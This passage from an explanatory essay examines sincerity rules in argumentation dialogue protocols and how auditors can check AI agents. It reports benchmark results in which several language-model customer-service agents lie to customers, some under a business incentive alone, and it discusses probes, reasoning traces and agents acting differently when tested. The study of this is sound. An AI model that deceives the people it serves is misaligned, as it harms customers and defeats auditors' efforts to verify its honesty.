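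The agent then talks to a simulated customer for up to ten turns. In one setting, its private prompt contains a business reason to withhold the refund but no mention of lying. In another, the prompt includes instructions to deny the entitlement and give a false explanation. The benchmark has 112 cases from eight areas, such as airline refunds and debt collection. In 48 of them, the company is right to refuse. These cases test whether the agent and the judge can tell a justified refusal from a false one.

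The study covers 18 models. These are the lying rates of seven of them when the customer starts out suspicious:

| Model | Business incentive only | Instructed to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0% | 14.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.6% | 35.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.1% | 82.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.4% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.1% | 85.9% |

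For several models, the owner's instructions matter far more than the incentive. An auditor who tests Gemini 2.5 Flash without the owner's prompt will learn little about how an agent built on it behaves. The auditor should examine the whole agent, including the system prompt, the tools and the exact version of the model. This doesn't require the model's weights, only a copy of the agent to question in private. Bob can't do this himself during a negotiation, because Avi has the same reason to mislead him when he asks again.

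Customers can still catch some lies by checking the facts. The simulated customers could look up the policy and their own records. Looking up the policy can show that a statement is false, but not that the agent knew it was false. Among the 11 models that lied in at least a fifth of the scored conversations with suspicious customers under the incentive alone, suspicious customers detected 72% of the lies on average and trusting customers detected 32%. The simulated customers behaved in a fixed way, so we can't infer from these figures how often people would notice.

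A zero in the table is weaker evidence than a successful model check. MABLE's result covers every possible run of the two small agents, while each figure in the table comes from at most 64 scored conversations. Even if those conversations were independent and representative, finding no lies in 64 of them would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to about 4.6%.

Results like these also give only a rate, but a sincerity condition applies to each message. If Avi's model lies in 9% of conversations like this one, Bob has some reason for caution but can't conclude that Avi lied about the airbag. To judge that claim, the auditor would have to give a copy of Avi the same prompt and information, remove the incentive, and ask whether the car has an airbag. If the copy consistently says no, that is good evidence that Avi broke the rule.

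That evidence still depends on two assumptions. One is that removing the incentive doesn't change what the model believes. Ren and colleagues tried to ensure this by excluding prompts that claim to present new evidence, since a model might reasonably change its mind in response. The other is that the agent behaves in tests as it does in real use. Ren and colleagues also avoided obviously invented names such as "ABC Company" because these could make an example look like a test. An auditor who uses the agent's real prompt and messages avoids that clue, though a sudden neutral question might also suggest a test.

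Bob shouldn't treat confident wording as a sign of sincerity. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) separately measures the belief a model reports and how strongly its answer commits to a statement. In Qwen and GLM models, the two diverge even when nobody has asked for a falsehood.

### Written reasoning and internal signals

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an auditor might find a plan to mislead in it. Ren and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for every model, because the reasoning may be censored or unavailable. Even when the reasoning is available, it is still the model's output and may leave out what led to the answer. An explicit plan to lie is therefore strong evidence of insincerity, but finding no such plan is only weak evidence that the model is sincere.

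Researchers can also examine the model's internal activity. They commonly record it while the model processes statements known to be true or false, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. If the probe works on new statements, the model's internal state contains information about whether they are true. But the model may not be using that information, and a probe that works on plain factual statements may not work in a negotiation.

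*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* includes a small pilot with a related tool, which translates a model's internal state into the words it is inclined towards. In 16 short scenarios, two open-weight models had to say whether a customer was eligible for something. When the models were told to deny it, their internal signal for "yes" was weaker as they answered than under an honest prompt, although it had been similar when the customer asked. The researchers warn against reading this signal as a direct measure of belief or intention. An auditor using it to enforce a sincerity condition would have to decide when in the conversation to measure it and how strong it must be to count as belief. Those decisions resemble the choice between a score of 50 and 95 for Avi's photographs, and auditors could reasonably make them differently.

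## What public rules cannot guarantee

A designer who doesn't want to rely on tests of belief can leave sincerity out of the rules and give the protocol a public semantics. But Avi can then obey every rule and still mislead Bob, by lying or by withholding something that matters.

### A legal dialogue with the wrong result

Return to the used car, where *p* is "it has an airbag", *q* is "it is safe" and *f* is "the airbag is faulty". This time the rule that links airbags to safety has exceptions. The agents start with these beliefs:

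- Σ_Avi = {*p*, *f*, if *p* then normally *q*}
- Σ_Bob = {if *f* then not-*q*}

A mechanic has told Avi about the fault, but Avi doesn't think it affects safety. Bob knows that such faults are dangerous, but not that this car has one. The rule about faults has no exceptions, so it overrides the rule about airbags. The two belief bases therefore support not-*q* together, although neither does alone.

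The agents follow the same four rules as in the monitor example. An argument commits its speaker to its premises, and Avi wins if Bob concedes *q*.

| | Move | Why it is legal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avi claims *q* | he is not committed to not-*q* |
| 2 | Bob asks why *q* | Avi is committed to *q* |
| 3 | Avi argues *q* since {*p*, if *p* then normally *q*} | it answers the challenge |
| 4 | Bob argues not-*q* since {*f*, if *f* then not-*q*} | he is not committed to the negation of either premise |
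| 5 | Avi asks why *f* | Bob is committed to *f* |
| 6 | Bob retracts *f* | it answers the challenge |
| 7 | Bob concedes *q* | Avi is committed to *q*, and Bob is not committed to not-*q* |

Bob is guessing at move 4. Avi knows the guess is right, but he replies with a challenge, which commits him to nothing. Bob has no evidence, so he gives up the point and then the argument.

Avi hasn't lied, because he believes both of his premises and his beliefs support *q*. If the protocol also contained the belief rule, an auditor who could read both belief bases would clear Avi and report Bob, because Bob used a premise that he didn't believe. The rule would therefore have prohibited the only move that brought up the fault.

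Avi could also win by lying. At move 5 he could claim not-*f*, and if Bob asked why, he could say that a mechanic had just inspected the airbag and found nothing wrong. If Bob challenged that too, Avi could invent something else. The rules permit all of these lies, although they make lying more work and each lie gives Bob another statement to check with the mechanic.

Agents can also mislead each other about the strength of evidence. In one of Prakken's examples, the proponent has an argument for a claim, the opponent has one against it, and their combined belief bases don't settle which is stronger, which leaves the dispute undecided. The proponent argues that his own rule takes priority, using a premise he doesn't believe. This move is legal and puts him ahead, though the opponent can still challenge the premise.

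### Two kinds of correctness

Whether Avi's win is a mistake depends on what the outcome is supposed to match. Let S_d be the set of premises that the agents have put forward in dialogue d and not withdrawn. A set of statements *supports* *q* if it yields an argument for *q* that survives every counterargument from the same set. There are then two standards:

- The outcome is *correct about the record* if Avi wins exactly when S_d supports *q*.
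- The outcome is *correct about beliefs* if Avi wins exactly when Σ_Avi and Σ_Bob together support *q*.

At the end of the car dialogue, S_d contains *p* and both rules but not *f*, so it supports *q*. Avi's win is consistent with the record but not with the agents' beliefs.

Public rules can ensure that the outcome is correct relative to the record, because S_d depends only on the dialogue history. In the simplest case, the outcome rule requires everyone to work out what S_d supports and declare the winner accordingly.

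Public rules cannot guarantee that a conversation's outcome matches what the agents' joint beliefs support. Another Avi who has never heard of the fault would have the belief base {*p*, if *p* then normally *q*}. He could have the same conversation with Bob, and he should win it, because their joint beliefs support *q*. Since the conversations are identical, a public outcome rule has to give both Avis the same result, which will be wrong for one of them.

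To get from the first standard to the second, we need two assumptions about the agents' strategies:

- *Truthfulness*: the agents put forward only premises that they believe.
- *Disclosure*: they put forward everything they believe that could affect whether their joint beliefs support *q*.

If both hold, S_d supports *q* exactly when the joint beliefs do.

The effect of each assumption depends on the logic. In classical logic, a new premise never removes a conclusion, so if the agents are truthful, anything that follows from S_d also follows from their joint beliefs. Silence can then only prevent a win that the speaker deserved. When rules have exceptions, a new premise can defeat an argument that was sound without it, so silence can produce an undeserved win even if every premise in S_d is sincere.

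Disclosure is harder to achieve than truthfulness because an agent may not know what is relevant. At move 3, Avi sees no connection between the fault and the car's safety, so he could honestly leave it out. By move 5, Bob has told him about the connection. A modest disclosure rule would require an agent to concede any premise of its partner's argument that it believes. Avi would then have to concede *f*, and Bob's argument would prevail. But this rule refers to Σ_Avi, so putting it in the protocol would make the semantics private.

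### Theorems about the record

Much of the formal work on public protocols concerns the first standard. In *A General Framework for Sound Assumption-based Argumentation Dialogues*, Fan and Toni (2014) prove results for two agents who build a shared argument by stating rules, assumptions and contraries. An assumption is a premise an agent adopts without proof, and a contrary is a statement that, if derived, defeats the assumption. For example, Avi might assume that the airbag works, and Bob might give "the airbag is faulty" as the contrary.

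Fan and Toni call their protocols *legal-move functions*. These protocols don't require agents to believe what they say, and Fan and Toni explicitly allow for agents that make up rules. An agent may also pass, either because it has nothing to add or doesn't want to reveal what it knows.

Fan and Toni then ask whether the claim is acceptable given everything the agents have said. They use three standards:

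- A claim is *admissible* if it belongs to a position that doesn't attack itself and has an answer to every attack.
- It is *grounded* if one can reach it by starting from arguments that nobody attacks and adding the arguments they defend. This is how Parsons and colleagues defined their acceptable arguments.
- It is *ideal* if it belongs to an admissible position that is part of every largest possible admissible position.

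If two agents each state one assumption, the assumptions attack each other, and nobody says anything else, then each assumption is admissible on its own, but neither is grounded or ideal. A designer who wants the outcome to follow from what the agents said must therefore choose a standard first. In one of Modgil's worked dialogues, the proponent wins under a standard equivalent to admissibility and loses under the grounded one.

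The main theorem guarantees that a claim is grounded if the dialogue has the following properties:

- Every contribution after the claim extends an earlier argument, identifies an assumption or begins a counterargument. Each assumption has a contrary, and no assumption is also the conclusion of a rule.
- The agents finish an argument before they attack it, and they pursue only one line of defence.
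- The dialogue is *exhaustive*, which means that nothing the agents have already said could still be added at another point where it applies.
- The side defending the claim has finished its own arguments and answered every completed attack.
- That side doesn't rely on any assumption that it attacks in the other side's arguments.

Fan and Toni also consider a rule against repeating the same attack on the same assumption. With this rule, their theorem guarantees only that the claim is admissible. When two assumptions attack each other, agents without the rule would have to repeat their attacks forever, so a finished dialogue can't rest on such a standoff. With the rule, they can stop while the standoff remains, so showing that a claim is ideal also requires checking that none of the opposing arguments belongs to an admissible position. Similar results hold when the agents explore several lines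 of defence, provided that at least one succeeds.

None of these conditions requires what the agents say to match what they believe. Fan and Toni point out that even the exhaustive condition doesn't force agents to contribute all the relevant information they hold.

In an example based on the film *Twelve Angry Men*, two jurors discuss whether a boy is innocent of murder after two witnesses have testified against him. The jurors reject the first witness because the second contradicts him. One juror then says that the second witness is not believable if she has poor eyesight, and the other confirms that she does. No evidence against the boy remains, so the claim that he is innocent is grounded.

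Now suppose that the other juror knows about her eyesight but passes, which the protocol allows. The second witness's evidence then stands, and the claim that the boy is innocent is not admissible. The jurors have the same beliefs in both versions, and both outcomes are correct given the record.

Correctness about the record can be hard to prove if a protocol determines the winner less directly. Modgil gives one method that evaluates the arguments in the commitment stores and a second that follows the replies. In the second, a move is *out* if at least one attacking reply to it is *in*, and otherwise it is in. The proponent wins if his opening move is in and the arguments available from his surviving moves don't conflict.

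Modgil conjectures that the two methods agree if play is "logically perfect". This means roughly that the agents challenge every premise they can and make every legal reply that uses an argument they can build from what they have said. He leaves the proof for later work. He reports that Prakken proved a similar result in 2005 for the grounded standard, in a framework where the relative strength of arguments is fixed from the start. Modgil's agents can argue about strength, such as whether to trust CNN's weather forecast over the BBC's. But even logically perfect agents don't have to reveal their private beliefs, since the definition covers only arguments they can build from what they have said.

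### When the rules refer to beliefs

Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud put beliefs into the rules through their assertion and acceptance attitudes, but according to Prakken, the results are mixed. Parsons and McBurney proved for one protocol that if both agents end up committed to a claim, their joint beliefs support it. Parsons and colleagues proved that this doesn't always hold in another protocol.

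The car example shows how agreement can go wrong. Suppose Avi and Bob adopt the strictest attitudes, thoughtful for asserting and skeptical for accepting, and the airbag rule, "if *p* then *q*", is the weakest of their initial beliefs. Avi can't find an argument against *q* in his own belief base, so he may claim it. Bob can use his own beliefs and what Avi has said, but not *f*, so he can't find an objection either. The protocol then requires him to accept *q*. Both agents have applied their tests correctly, but neither could test the claim against both belief bases.

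Public rules can also prevent agents from agreeing on a claim that their combined beliefs support. In another of Prakken's examples, adapted here to the car, Avi firmly believes *p* and "if *p* then *q*", while Bob weakly believes not-*q*. Their combined beliefs support *q*, and Avi claims it. If public claims count as weaker than private beliefs, a cautious or skeptical Bob must reply by claiming not-*q*. Avi then has to ask why, and Bob can only offer not-*q* as its own support. A ban on repetition ends the dialogue without agreement, before Avi can state his stronger argument. Prakken notes that in some such cases no legal dialogue leads to agreement.

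He also suggests a weaker property that designers could aim for. Whenever the agents' joint beliefs support a claim at the start, at least one legal dialogue should end with both agents committed to it. A public protocol can suit this goal because it doesn't stop a willing agent from saying what it knows. The protocol can make the right outcome possible, but whether the agents reach it depends on their strategies.

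### Private and public state in one model

To study strategies, a developer needs a model that includes agents' beliefs but keeps them separate from the messages. Black and Hunter provide one in *Executable Logic for Dialogical Argumentation*. Each step of a dialogue has a private state for each agent and a public state that both can read. An agent's *action rules* determine what it could do next, given its private state and the public one, and a *selection function* picks from these options. The chosen actions update the states. One simple action rule, for example, makes an agent claim whatever it believes.

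Black and Hunter run a version of the car dialogue in which Paul defends the car and Olga doubts that it is safe. They specify the beliefs as follows:

| Agent | Facts it believes | Rules it believes |
|---|---|---|
| Paul | the car has an airbag; the newspapers are unreliable | an airbag makes the car safe; if the newspapers are unreliable, airbags don't explode |
| Olga | the car has an airbag; airbags explode; the car is fast | exploding airbags make it unsafe; high speed makes it unsafe |

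Both agents use the same action rules. They present only arguments whose premises they believe and concede any premise of the other's argument that they believe. Paul claims that the car is safe and, when Olga asks why, cites the airbag. Olga concedes that the car has one but gives two arguments against him, one about explosions and one about speed. Paul answers the first by saying that the newspapers are unreliable, but he has no answer to the second.

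A developer can change a rule and run the dialogue again. Without the rule for presenting counterarguments, Olga would concede that the car has an airbag and say nothing more, leaving Paul's argument unopposed. The agents would start with the same beliefs in both runs, and only Olga's strategy would differ.

Avi and Bob do no better with Black and Hunter's original rules. Avi would have to concede *f* if Bob used it in an argument, but Bob doesn't believe *f*, so he can't use it, and the fault never comes up. This suggests that a protocol with sincere arguments also needs questions, which assert nothing. Prakken includes a question among the common locutions, but one of the usual replies is to take no position. Under public rules, Avi could legally give that reply even though he knows the answer.

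Black and Hunter show that if each action rule has only finitely many instances, some finite state machine accepts exactly the finite dialogues that are possible from a given starting state. A developer who controls both agents could use this machine to examine their possible dialogues and compare each result with the agents' joint beliefs. An outside observer can't do the same for a real negotiation, because the starting state includes the agents' private beliefs.

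### Moving sincerity into the strategy

One proposal is to keep the protocol public and leave all choices that depend on beliefs to the agents' strategies. This doesn't weaken any theorem, provided that the requirements removed from the protocol become assumptions about those strategies. Suppose someone proves that outcomes are correct about beliefs under a protocol that requires truthfulness and disclosure. If the designer removes those requirements but the agents still follow them, the dialogues and outcomes stay the same. The original theorem was already of little use for agents that secretly broke the rules.

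Under the public protocol, an observer can judge the legality of every move, and a developer can test the strategy as a separate component. But Bob still has to decide whether to trust Avi, and he loses a ground for complaint. If he later finds the mechanic's report, he can show that Avi knew about the fault. This would prove a violation under a protocol with a duty to disclose, but Avi has broken no rule of the public one. The choice between the two protocols therefore depends partly on whether such evidence is likely to emerge and whether anyone would act on it.

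The negotiation protocol in van Veenen and Prakken's *A Protocol for Arguing about Rejections in Negotiation* takes the public approach. It guarantees that if a negotiation begins with a request and ends with an accepted offer, the offer is consistent with the request and settles every issue in it. In the paper's example, Paul asks about the brand and price of a car and eventually accepts an Audi for 10,000. The rules ensure that the deal specifies a brand and a price, but they can't ensure that the car is an Audi.

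The protocol also lets a seller dispute a customer's reasons for rejecting an offer. If the customer turns down a Peugeot because he thinks French cars are unsafe, the seller can try to persuade him otherwise. Anything the customer concedes then restricts him in the rest of the negotiation. This is useful if he was wrong about French cars, but a successful lie about safety can also affect the deal.

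Van Veenen and Prakken also accept that endless challenges may keep a dialogue from finishing. They regard this as a benefit, since real agents may consult databases or ask for advice during a dialogue and so acquire new reasons. But an agent with nothing to contribute can also keep making challenges to avoid losing.

### Making honesty pay

Incentives can partly replace a sincerity rule when the truth comes out later. Suppose the car is worth $4,000 with a working airbag and $2,500 with a faulty one, so Avi gains $1,500 by hiding the fault. If buyers discover such faults 60% of the time, a penalty above $2,500 makes hiding them unprofitable on average, because 0.6 × $2,500 = $1,500.

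The protocol could impose this penalty through a warranty that commits Avi to pay Bob $3,000 if a mechanic finds that the airbag was faulty at the time of sale. The mechanic's report is a public event, so nobody has to find out what Avi believed. The warranty also applies if Avi said nothing about the airbag, because the payment depends on the fault and not on what Avi said.

However, a warranty differs from a sincerity condition because it penalises an honest seller who didn't know about the fault as much as one who hid it. Honest sellers may respond by inspecting their cars, which helps buyers, or by raising their prices. Like any other commitment, the warranty also needs someone who can make Avi pay.

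Penalties are much less useful for statements that nobody can check later, such as Avi's claim that he won't accept less than $4,000. In some cases, the designer can change the outcome rule so that lying brings no advantage, as in a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If the car is worth $4,300 to Bob and Carol bids $4,000, Bob can bid $4,300, win, and pay $4,000. Bidding more wouldn't lower the price, and if Carol had bid $4,400, a bid above hers would have made him pay more than the car is worth to him. A bid below $4,000 would lose him a bargain. Bob therefore does best by bidding what the car is worth to him, whatever Carol bids.

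Under this auction's public rules, the car goes to the bidder who values it most, provided that the bidders know their own valuations, pursue their own interests and don't collude. The rules don't make Avi disclose the fault, and Bob's valuation of $4,300 may rest on a false belief about the airbag.

In the KnownLieBench tests, the same business incentive led some language models to lie often and others not at all, so a designer can't assume that a penalty that would deter a rational seller will also deter the seller's agent. The penalty may still influence the agent's owner, who chooses the model and writes its instructions. Several of the models responded more to instructions than to the incentive, so a penalty that persuades owners not to order deception could prevent many of the lies.
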